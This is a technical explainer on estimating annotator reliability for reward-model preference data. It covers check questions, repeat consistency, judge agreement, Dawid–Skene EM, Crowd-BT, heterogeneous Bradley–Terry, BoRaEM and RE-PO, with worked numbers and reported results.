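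The more serious weakness is that check questions tend to be easier than real ones, even when developers draw them from real data. Suppose people choose correctly 95% of the time on half of all pairs, the easy ones, and 65% of the time on the other half, the hard ones. Overall accuracy is 80%. To build a test, the developer shows the pairs to three equally skilled experts and keeps those on which all three agree. Easy pairs now make up 73% of the test. An ordinary annotator will match the answer key 86% of the time, which raises the estimated β at a gap of 1 from 1.39 to 1.80. The key is also wrong on about one in seven of the remaining hard pairs, because all three experts chose the wrong response.

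Developers can make comparison pairs by damaging an excellent answer, or by having a language model pick the better response and a person confirm the choice. According to LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a set of tests for reward models, both techniques introduce bias and produce pairs unlike those that reward models score during training. The same objection applies to tests of annotators. Spotting a planted arithmetic error shows that an annotator was reading, but not that they can judge two competent answers about contract law. Check questions therefore need to come from the subjects that the annotator labels.

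### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question needs no answer key. An annotator compares two responses, sees the same pair again some days later, and either repeats the choice or reverses it. If they pick the better response with probability p each time, and the choices are independent, they will choose the same response twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days, which corresponds to p = 0.8. At a gap of 1, that would again give β = 1.39. But p = 0.2 gives the same repeat rate, because someone who reads the scale backwards repeats their choices as often as a good annotator does. We therefore cannot tell from consistency alone whether β is 1.39 or −1.39.

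Even for an annotator who reads the scale correctly, 80% is an upper limit on average accuracy, because real pairs differ in difficulty. If the annotator chose at random on half the pairs and was 92% accurate on the other half, consistency would also be 68%, but average accuracy would be only 71%. Repeated pairs also give less information than check questions. When 14 of 20 repeated choices match, the estimate of p is 82%, but the 95% interval runs from 50% to 92%.

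A low consistency score can reflect difficult pairs rather than an unreliable annotator. A careful annotator with β = 1 will repeat only 53% of their choices when the gap is 0.5, because the responses are almost equally good. Comparing two annotators by their consistency is fair only if they repeated the same pairs, or pairs of similar difficulty.

High consistency can mislead as well, since people may remember their earlier choice or hold a stable opinion that is wrong. A novice who always prefers the fluent answer to the correct one will score 100% on a repeat test. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an assumption behind most reward models, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. This doesn't hold for people with settled tastes, whose second answer is not a fresh draw.

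Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a fuller set of consistency measures, borrowed from survey research. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items that an annotator answers the same way each time. Framing consistency is the share of answers that stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and order consistency is the share that stay the same when the two responses swap places. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between an annotator's answers to different questions about one underlying value. Where annotators give scores out of 100, two scores count as the same if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 15 points.

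The measures combine into one score per annotator,

Reliability = g(temporal, framing, order, cross-item)

where g can be a weighted average, the minimum of the four, or a procedure that checks temporal consistency and then framing consistency. The choice matters for someone who always clicks the response on the left. If the repeats keep the original order, that person has perfect temporal consistency and an order consistency of zero. Averaging those two gives a respectable-looking 0.5, while the minimum gives 0.

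Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's training loss by the score. Because this is loss weighting, it leaves the fitted gap too small wherever unreliable annotators pull it towards zero. Also, if the score is temporal consistency, an annotator who labels at random scores 0.5 and so gets half the weight of a perfect one, despite providing no information. Using twice the consistency minus 1 instead gives the random annotator zero weight. The square root of that number is 2p − 1, which on very easy pairs equals the flip model's 2q − 1, provided the annotator isn't reversing the scale and errs independently each time.

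The researchers measured how common inconsistency is by finding near-identical items that the same person had scored twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs in PRISM, and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the pooled rate of 20%. Consistent annotators must therefore have supplied most of the pairs, and many individual rates probably rest on a handful of scores.

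Some of the inconsistencies are hard to excuse. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The researchers classified 44 large differences on identical PRISM items and attributed 25 to annotators having no real opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot and four to confusion about the task. Only one looked like a real but unsettled view. The classification depended heavily on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about such content. These rates may overstate the inconsistency of pairwise labels, because scoring out of 100 requires a steady sense of what 50 means and choosing between two responses does not.

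Annotators who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent, so carelessness does not explain all of the inconsistency. This is further evidence that easy check questions miss part of the problem. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation between annotators, so screening by these traits would not help.

Weighting by consistency can change what the reward model learns about harm. PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, so their inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has no room to differ by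 15 points and will look very consistent. The data don't show that the stricter annotators were right, so a developer who weights by consistency may be choosing a stricter standard without meaning to.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect someone who steadily applies the wrong criterion. One annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both may score perfectly on these checks. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves reward models.

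### Comparing annotators with a stronger judge

A stronger judge could be an expert, a language model or a group of existing reward models. Its labels act as an answer key for ordinary comparisons, which avoids both the easy questions and the blindness of repeat tests to stable errors. But the judge makes mistakes too, and agreement with it is not the same as accuracy. If the judge is right with probability j, and its errors are independent of the annotator's, an annotator with accuracy a agrees with it at a rate of

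aj + (1 − a)(1 − j)

An annotator who is 80% accurate will agree with an 86% accurate judge only 71.6% of the time. Treating that agreement rate as the annotator's accuracy would give β = 0.92 at a gap of 1, instead of the correct 1.39. Solving the formula for the annotator's accuracy, a, removes the error, as long as the annotator's and judge's mistakes are independent.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, made this kind of comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They took eight of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and counted how many scored the human annotator's chosen response higher.

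| Reward models agreeing with the human label | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

Some of the rejected labels are plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred a reply suggesting that the user ask the dog what it needs. The other reply recommended a bed and toys, and all eight models ranked it higher.

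Three people checked the committee by relabelling 40 comparisons from each of the four groups and explaining their choices. Unlike the original annotators, they could answer that both responses were good or both bad. The more models had supported an original label, the more often the new annotators supported it too. In some comparisons, no model agreed with the original label and most of the new annotators also opposed it. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of these to plain mislabelling, which is at most about 25 mistakes because the group had only 40 comparisons.

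Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of cases. The rest came mostly from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds for a good answer. Many harmlessness comparisons were between two bad responses. A reward model must still score one of them higher, so the committee's disagreement with a human label there is weak evidence about the annotator's reliability.

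Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned version won or tied 77% of its comparisons against one trained on the original. Ties inflate that figure, and GPT-4's preferences may overlap with the committee's.

Eight votes also provide less evidence than they appear to. If each model were 80% accurate and erred independently, the odds against a label that all eight rejected would be about 65,000 to 1. But reward models typically learn from a few popular datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4's accuracy, 86.0% on RewardBench, limits the quality of such data. If several committee members learned the same mistakes from it, the evidence from their unanimous vote may be closer to that of one independent vote than eight.

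Some of those shared mistakes could come from a preference for longer responses. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, report that language-model judges have a notable bias towards them. They separate a response's desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, from the amount of information it contains, which depends on length. A judge that rewards the amount of information will overrate annotators who do the same. Suppose a judge is wrong on 14% of pairs because it prefers longer responses. An annotator who makes all the same mistakes, plus others on a further 6% of pairs, is 80% accurate and agrees with the judge 94% of the time. An expert who is 95% accurate, and whose errors fall on other pairs, agrees with the judge only 81% of the time, so the judge would rank the expert far below the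 less accurate annotator.

The developer can estimate one q per annotator by averaging that person's agreement with the committee over many comparisons, so that their individual labels still count. If each comparison instead gets its own q, equal to the share of the committee that agrees with the human label, the human labels have no effect on training. For example, if six of eight models prefer A, a human vote for A gets q = 0.75 and a human vote for B gets q = 0.25, and the flip model assigns the two labels the same loss. The reward model would then learn the committee's preferences whatever the annotators said. Averaging by annotator requires records of who labelled what, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two of the four datasets it examined had discarded them.

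A machine judge is also not obviously stronger than the people it would rate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two agreement rates for each of several labelling methods. A language model alone reached 75% and 63%, people without AI tools reached 81% and 76%, and a language model guided by human labels and relevant past examples reached 93% and 84%. Models have improved greatly since, so machines may now rank differently against people. Still, the benefit of human guidance suggests that a developer should test a judge on the task at hand before trusting it to rate people.

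Testing the judge still requires human labels. *Whose Gold?* reports that a judge's measured agreement with people varies with who supplied the reference labels, by roughly as much as the effects that studies report. It also found that swapping the order of the responses reversed a judge's choice in 24.5% to 44.6% of cases, compared with 50% for random choices. Developers should at least show a judge every pair in both orders. If they use several judges, they face the original problem again, because judges, like annotators, differ in reliability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes recent work showing that ignoring these differences can produce biased estimates with confidence intervals that are too narrow.

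### Working out in advance where annotators will err

Developers often know, before anyone labels a comparison, why annotators might judge it unreliably. For instance, an annotator with five minutes cannot check twenty citations, and most people cannot follow a proof in number theory. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan propose using such information to adjust the Bradley–Terry model for gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. They also wrote a 2025 preprint on the subject, *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models*.

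Singhal and colleagues present the method as a complement to existing remedies. Developers can restrict annotators to easy questions, give them an AI assistant, or rely mainly on AI feedback with light human supervision, but Singhal and colleagues are unsure how well any of these will scale. Modelling the annotator does not change how data is collected, and it can be used with either RLHF or DPO.

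The workshop abstract does not specify whether the adjustment follows the scale model, the flip model or something else. It also omits how each comparison gets its reliability, the datasets and baselines, and the learned weights for length and correctness. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether the extra weight on factuality in the paper's preference models is justified, because a method of this kind could add unwarranted weight. Under the scale model, assuming that annotators have β = 0.25 when they judge accuracy multiplies its learned value by four. If their true β is 0.5, the correct factor is two, and the reward model's weight on accuracy is twice what it should be. Since a correct adjustment and an excessive one would both raise the weight on factuality, telling them apart requires an independent measure of how often annotators miss factual errors. Check questions with planted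 mistakes are well suited to measuring this.

Response times might offer evidence that is easier to collect, since people tend to hesitate over close comparisons. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues treat them as a possible signal of preference strength but warn that they are noisy and confounded. An annotator may answer quickly because the choice is obvious, because they read fast or because they didn't read the responses, and these cases call for very different values of β.

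A more ambitious approach replaces the reliability number with a model of what the annotator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* does this for evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system has done. For the crowdworkers who preferred responses containing dead links, a low β treats the choices as partly random but preserves the direction of the mistake, so the reward model still learns that dead links are good. If the developer knows that the workers assumed the links worked, the same choices become evidence that people value working sources. However, the developer must know what each evaluator believed, and the paper analyses when feedback remains ambiguous even then. It proposes a relaxation called belief model covering to reduce the dependence on an exact account of people's beliefs.

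## Estimating reliability and item scores together

Developers often have no answer key and no judge they trust, but they can still estimate reliability from the labels if several annotators work on overlapping material, because careless annotators disagree with careful ones more than the careful ones disagree with each other. Most of the methods come from research on crowdsourced ranking, in which many workers compare items from a fixed list, such as texts to be sorted by difficulty. These methods estimate the workers' reliabilities and the items' scores from the same labels, and generally assume that workers make mistakes independently.

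### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) showed, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when the true answers are unknown.

A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose three annotators label the same long list of pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Cal are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and Ben and Cal agree with each other on 52%. Anyone can count these agreements without knowing a single right answer. For two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

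2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cal, and 0.04 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 for Ana, so her accuracy is 90% (or 10%, if most annotators are usually wrong).

The calculation fails badly when errors are not independent. If a shared bias leads Ben and Cal to make identical choices on every pair, the same arithmetic gives each of them an accuracy of 100% and Ana only 58%.

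With more annotators and missing labels, Dawid and Skene use expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is right. If Ana picks response A and the other two pick B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right even though most annotators picked B. The second step re-estimates the accuracies. Ana's label on this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two labels as 0.2 each, and an annotator's new accuracy is the average of these values over all their labels. The algorithm can start with accuracies estimated from majority votes.

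EM does not always find the best estimates, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that it is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where no small change in the estimates improves the fit to first order. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves convergence rates for a modified version, but warns that the method can lose accuracy when its model of errors is wrong, whereas majority voting is robust to this.

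The full Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator a separate error rate for every way of confusing one answer with another. For a pair of responses, this means two error rates, one for when the left response is better and one for when the right is, so the model can detect an annotator who always clicks on the left. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) finds that the full model often overfits small datasets and describes a simpler version with one accuracy per worker. On very easy pairs, this accuracy is the same as q in the flip model.

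### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method treats each question separately, so a question that only one person has answered adds no information. Item scores remove this limitation by linking the pairs. If other workers have established that text X is harder than Y and that Y is harder than Z, a worker's choice between X and Z is evidence about that worker's reliability, even if nobody else has compared the two.

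Crowd-BT, the flip-model method of Chen and colleagues, searches for the scores and q values that make all the observed choices most probable. It alternates between improving the scores with every q fixed and improving each q with the scores fixed. An item that never loses would get an infinite score, so the method adds an imaginary item and assumes that a perfect annotator has compared it twice with every real item, with each item winning once. This pulls all the scores towards the imaginary item's score.

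The likelihood can have several peaks, so the starting point matters. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with q = 1 for everyone if most annotators are good, and otherwise using a few check questions. They tested both on simulated data with 100 items, 100 annotators and 4,000 labels, ten for each of 400 pairs. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average annotator accuracy | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at q = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from 5 check questions |
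|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

Crowd-BT did well at an average accuracy of 50% because individual annotators' accuracies varied widely around that average. If all of them had been guessing, their answers would have contained no information about the ranking. At an average accuracy of 33%, starting from q = 1 produced a nearly perfect ranking in reverse order, because Crowd-BT separated the good annotators from the bad but classed the bad ones as good. Five check questions were enough to prevent this.

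A second simulation kept the total at 4,000 labels but changed how many went to each pair. Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of item pairs correctly with one label on each of 4,000 pairs, but only 79.3% with 20 labels on each of 200 pairs. The estimated q values were accurate in both cases, correlating with the true values at 0.96 and 0.97. Reliability can therefore be estimated without repeating pairs, as long as the items recur. Each item appeared in about 80 comparisons in the simulation with one label per pair.

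The gains on real data were smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 workers which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. With the same regularisation for every method, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly and ordinary Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores lowered accuracy to 66.9%, probably because it counts a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. About half the workers had an estimated q near 1, so there was relatively little unreliability to correct.

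### The heterogeneous Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

Jin and colleagues estimate reliability with the scale model instead. Their heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model is σ(βΔ) with a separate β for each worker. They also propose a heterogeneous Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with that of the normal distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(βΔ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two curves have similar shapes, and the two models performed similarly in the experiments.

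Finding the best scores with the reliabilities fixed is a convex problem, as is finding the best reliabilities with the scores fixed, so any local optimum of either problem is also a global one. Finding both at once is not convex. Jin and colleagues therefore alternate between small steps that improve the scores and small steps that improve the reliabilities. A worker's β rises if they choose the higher-scoring item more often than the model predicts. They also average the loss within each worker before averaging across workers, which prevents a few prolific workers from dominating the fit but gives a worker with 16 labels as much influence on the scores as one with 1,600.

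The measure of performance was Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. In one simulation, three workers with β = 10 and six with β = 0.25 compared 20 items whose scores lay between 0 and 1. With 80% of the possible comparisons recorded, tau was 0.879 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, 0.962 for Crowd-BT and 0.964 for the heterogeneous model. When a third of each group reversed their choices, tau fell to 0.614 for the ordinary model but stayed at about 0.97 for the other two. When all nine workers had β = 2.5, estimating reliability did not help.

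The simulated workers followed the scale model, so Crowd-BT used the wrong formula, yet its tau was usually within about 0.01 of the heterogeneous model's. Ranking items mainly requires identifying which workers to trust, and either formula can be used to do that. Tau ignores the sizes of the gaps between item scores, but the two formulas differ most in those sizes, and the sizes matter for training a language model.

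Sparse data caused much more trouble. With 20% of comparisons recorded, a third of workers reversing their choices and β values of 5 and 0.25, the heterogeneous model averaged 0.709, with a standard deviation of 0.380 across 100 runs. This wide spread suggests that some runs produced a reversed ranking.

Jin and colleagues also asked 199 online workers which of two countries had more people, using 105 pairs drawn from 15 countries. Tau was 0.752 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, 0.771 for Crowd-BT and 0.790 for the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model. The three methods ordered 92, 93 and 94 pairs correctly, so the heterogeneous model gained only two pairs over ordinary Bradley–Terry. Each figure is also the method's best result over several regularisation settings, and a developer without the true ranking could not have known which setting was best.

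### How BoRaEM works

The BoRaEM algorithm (Shejole et al., 2026) fits the same scale model without small gradient steps. For each comparison, let d be the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's score. The probability of the observed choice is σ(η), where η = βd. Because σ is S-shaped, the best β and scores have no simple formula. They would have one if the log-likelihood were quadratic in η.

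A statistical device called Pólya–Gamma augmentation makes it quadratic. It attaches to each comparison an invented positive random number ω, whose distribution is chosen so that

σ(η) = ½ e^(η/2) × the average of e^(−ωη²/2) over ω

If ω were known, the log-likelihood of the comparison would be η/2 − ωη²/2 plus a constant, which is quadratic in η. EM can then treat ω as the hidden quantity, much as Dawid and Skene treat the true answer. But ω has no meaning outside the calculation, and doesn't represent the worker's attention or the difficulty of the pair.

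The first step of each round replaces ω with its expected value under the current estimates,

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η)

or 1/4 when η is 0. It falls to 0.23 at η = 1 and 0.10 at η = 5. The second step holds every κ fixed and finds the reliabilities and scores that maximise the sum of the parabolas.

**The reliability update.** With the scores fixed, each worker's best β is

β = Σd / (2Σκd²)

where the sums run over that worker's comparisons. Suppose a worker compares ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and gets eight right. Then Σd = 8 − 2 = 6 and Σd² = 10. Starting from κ = 1/4, the update gives

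β = 6 / (2 × 0.25 × 10) = 1.2

At β = 1.2, κ falls to 0.224 and the next update gives 1.34. Further rounds give 1.37 and 1.38, and the sequence converges to log 4, or about 1.39. An accuracy of 80% on check questions with a gap of 1 would give the same β, because the scores serve as the answer key here. A worker who got five right would have β = 0, and one who got two right would have β = −1.39.

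The scale model also penalises mistakes on easy pairs heavily, because each mistake subtracts the pair's gap from the sum in the numerator. A worker who is right on five pairs with a gap of 1 but wrong on a single pair with a gap of 5 has Σd = 0, and therefore an estimated reliability of zero, which is far too low if the mistake was a misclick.

With the reliabilities fixed, an item's best score is a weighted average of estimates, one from each of its comparisons. Each estimate is the opponent's score plus 1/(2βκ) for a win, or minus that amount for a loss, and has weight β²κ. At κ = 1/4, a win judged by a worker with β = 1 gives an estimate 2 above the opponent's score. With β = 0.5, the estimate is 4 above but has a quarter of the weight. With β = −1, the estimate is 2 below. Because every item's score depends on its opponents' scores, the algorithm finds all the scores together by solving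 a system of linear equations. The solution is unique if the comparisons connect all the items and the average score is fixed at zero.

A careful annotator (β = 1) and a hurried one (β = 0.25) labelled the earlier pair. If both reliabilities are known and the estimated gap starts at zero, the first update raises it to 0.93 and the second to 0.99, after which it converges to the true value of 1.

The model depends only on the product of β and the score gap, so the scale has to be fixed by convention. After each round, BoRaEM shifts the scores to average zero and divides them by their root mean square, then multiplies every β by the same number to keep the products unchanged. The algorithm stops when a round improves the average log-likelihood by less than a millionth.

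The default settings start every β at 0.8 and every score at zero. The published pseudocode updates reliability first, but when all scores are zero, every d is zero and the data give no information about β, so the scores have to be updated first. The default version also adds 1 to the sum Σκd² in the update, which amounts to a prior centred on β = 0. For the worker with eight correct answers out of ten, this lowers the final estimate from 1.39 to about 0.90. With 80 correct out of 100, the estimate would be 1.31. The prior therefore pulls a new worker's estimate towards that of a guesser rather than a typical worker, which is cautious but leaves workers who contribute rarely with little influence.

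### Where BoRaEM helps

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the people's known ages gave the true order of 9,150 faces. Passage is a slightly reduced version of the reading-level data from the Crowd-BT experiments, with 11,763 comparisons of 472 texts. Accuracy below is the share of item pairs ranked in the right order.

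| Method | FaceAge accuracy | FaceAge running time | Passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 seconds | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 seconds | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | 79.20% | 83 seconds | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 seconds | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, modelling reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed the worst annotators, those who failed check questions with large age gaps. On Passage the gain was 1.6 points, but Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM. Jin and colleagues had found that their heterogeneous model slightly outperformed Crowd-BT on the reading-level data, so it remains unclear whether the scale or the flip model suits such workers better. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the other reliability-aware methods is speed.

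Modelling worker reliability helps much more when there are many bad workers. The researchers added simulated spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44.4% of all workers, giving each the same expected number of comparisons as a real worker. Three tests each used one kind of spammer: those who chose at random, those who always picked the same side of the screen, and those who deliberately reversed the answer. A fourth test mixed all three kinds equally. BoRaEM and both of Jin and colleagues' models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, which models the influence of irrelevant features such as screen position. Performance dropped substantially for ordinary Bradley–Terry, for Rank Centrality, which ranks items by a random walk over the comparisons, and for BARP, which models workers' biases towards groups of items.

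These simulated spammers are easy cases for a model with one β per worker. Random clicking corresponds to β = 0, as does always choosing the left item if the sides are randomised, and consistent reversal corresponds to a negative β. The tests did not include workers who are reliable on some items and wrong on others, or groups who share a mistaken criterion.

The synthetic experiments also show when not to estimate reliability. With 100 items, 500 workers and β drawn evenly from −1 to 1, the reliability-aware methods did far better than those that treat workers alike. On average half of these workers reverse their choices, so a developer would need evidence beyond the labels to tell which end of the ranking is the top. With β drawn from 0 to 1, which excludes workers who reverse their choices, ordinary Bradley–Terry and Rank Centrality did better on small datasets. The smallest had 2,000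 comparisons, or four per worker, which is too few to estimate 500 reliabilities as well as 100 scores. A developer with honest annotators and only a few labels from each may therefore do better to pool the labels without estimating reliability.

### What the convergence proof covers

Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of BoRaEM increases the likelihood and that the estimates converge to a stationary point. This is weaker than proving that they approach the true scores and reliabilities. A stationary point can be useless, such as the one where every score and every reliability is zero.

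A second result applies to the inner problem of each round, in which the κ values are fixed, but not to the likelihood as a whole. The products of reliability and score form a table with one row per worker and one column per item, and each comparison gives information about the difference between two entries in a row. Recovering such a table from limited measurements is a well-studied problem called matrix sensing. Under certain conditions, any local optimum of the inner problem is close to its global optimum, with an error that depends on how well a table of this form can fit the targets.

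The proof assumes that the worker and both items in each comparison are drawn independently and uniformly at random. Developers who send legal questions to lawyers and recipes to cooks break this assumption, as do platforms that let workers choose their tasks. The algorithm may still work in these cases, but the proof does not cover them.

The theorem also restricts scores to between −0.1 and 0.1 and reliabilities to between −1 and 1. Under these limits, even the best worker, comparing the best item with the worst, chooses correctly only 55% of the time. The worker who got eight out of ten right would be well outside these limits, as would most useful annotators.

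Two further assumptions of the proof conflict. The proof requires that no worker's comparisons form a loop, such as X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X, so each worker can compare fewer distinct pairs than there are items. It also requires the total number of comparisons to exceed the number of workers times the number of items, by a factor of more than 100,000 at the precision the theorem uses. Both could hold only if workers gave the same answers to the same few pairs over and over, which random assignment makes practically impossible. In FaceAge, the number of workers times the number of items is about 150 times the number of comparisons, so only the experiments support using BoRaEM on such data.

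Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the true scores and reliabilities, up to an error that shrinks as data accumulates. This is closer to what a developer wants, but the algorithm must start near the true values, and they leave to future work a method guaranteed to find such a starting point.

### When items do not recur

Hosseini and colleagues point out that all three ranking methods learn a separate score for each item on a fixed list. This works for 15 countries or 9,150 faces, but in reward-model data each response usually appears in only one comparison. If only one worker labels each comparison, a model with a separate score for every response can fit any label perfectly by scoring the chosen response far above the rejected one, so every worker looks perfectly reliable.

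If scores are predicted from the items' features, as reward models do from text, a single label is evidence about the annotator even when nobody else judged the pair. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) combines such a predictor with EM. Suppose the predictor scores A 2 points above B, which gives A an 88% chance of being better. If an annotator who errs 20% of the time picks B, the probability that A is better falls to 65%. The algorithm uses that probability as a soft label to retrain the predictor, and counts the annotator's choice as 0.65 of an error when it re-estimates their error rate.

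Gupta and Narayanan's model assumes that each pair has a single true preference, which all annotators see and sometimes misreport, whereas Crowd-BT draws a new preference for every label. If two items have equal scores and two annotators each report faithfully 90% of the time, Crowd-BT predicts that they will agree 50% of the time, while Gupta and Narayanan's model predicts 82%. Their assumption suits factual questions, where one answer is right even if the features cannot show which, but for two equally good poems it would count ordinary differences in taste as errors.

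## Training language models with inferred annotator reliability

Most preference datasets give each pair a single label, so a developer can't compare annotators directly and has to rely on a model that predicts scores from the text. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) tested this approach on image classification in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They trained a network on the raw labels, then assessed annotators by comparing their labels with the network's predictions.

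This can work because random errors have no pattern for a network to learn. If some workers are always right and others guess, the network learns mostly from the first group, and its predictions then match their labels much more often than the guessers' labels. In a test with 100 simulated workers and one label per image, the method did almost as well as one given every worker's true error rates. The gain was smaller on real labels for photographs, with about nine workers per image. The trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.433 with majority voting, 0.447 with ordinary EM, 0.451 with the new method and 0.512 with correct labels.

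The method requires a network that fits correct labels well and wrong ones badly, but a large network can memorise both. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows that minimising the ordinary loss on noisy data also minimises the loss on the wrong labels, which dominate training wherever errors are likely. *Command A* (2025), a report on the AI company Cohere's language model, describes reward models that memorised so much of the data that their performance collapsed on a second pass. Cohere therefore made only one pass over its main set of about 4 million comparisons.

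### A posterior for every label

RE-PO (Cao, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses a language model's own predictions in this way. It takes Crowd-BT's flip model and replaces the list of item scores with a network. Each label has a hidden variable that is 1 if the annotator reported faithfully and 0 if the label is reversed. The probability of faithful reporting is q.

Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the reported choice. *RE-PO* calculates the probability w that the label is correct as

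w = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

In terms of odds, this multiplies the model's odds for the label by the annotator's odds of reporting correctly, which are 7 to 3 when q = 0.7. If the model's odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the label, the product is 21 to 1, or a confidence of 0.95. If they are 9 to 1 against it, the confidence is 0.21.

The model then trains on the loss

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

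which counts the label as w votes for the reported choice and 1 − w votes for the other. The net pull towards the reported choice is w − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary DPO.

| Model's probability for the reported choice | Confidence in the label, q = 0.7 | Pull in RE-PO | Pull in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

In the last row, 79% of the vote goes to the opposite choice, but the model already gives that choice 90%, so the label still pulls weakly in its own direction. The same is true whenever q is above one half, because the annotator's odds then exceed 1 and w is larger than p. *RE-PO* describes the opposite term as flipping the direction of training when confidence is low, but an annotator's labels push the model the other way only when q is below one half.

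After each batch, the algorithm updates the reliability of every annotator who appears in it:

new q = (1 − α) × old q + α × average w of the annotator's labels in the batch

The main experiments start at q = 0.9 with α = 0.1. If an annotator's labels in a batch have an average confidence of 0.6, q falls from 0.90 to 0.87. At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so p is one half for every pair and w equals q, which means q can't change until the model has learned something about the pairs.

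This update would fail if the model memorised wrong labels. If the model gives a memorised wrong label a probability of 0.99, then with q = 0.9 the label's confidence is 0.999, and the mistake raises the annotator's estimated reliability. The RE-PO experiments largely avoid this by making one pass through the data, so the algorithm computes each label's confidence before the model has trained on that label. A second pass would not have this protection.

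The running average also quickly discounts older labels. After 20 updates, only 12% of the starting value remains. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator, and a batch of 64 will usually contain at most one label from any one annotator, so each reliability would depend mainly on that person's last 20 or so labels, which are about as informative as a short set of check questions.

### Extending the method to other losses

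IPO, SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO with different loss functions, and not all of them define a probability that the reported choice is right. *RE-PO* constructs one from any loss:

p = σ(loss if the label were reversed − loss for the label as reported)

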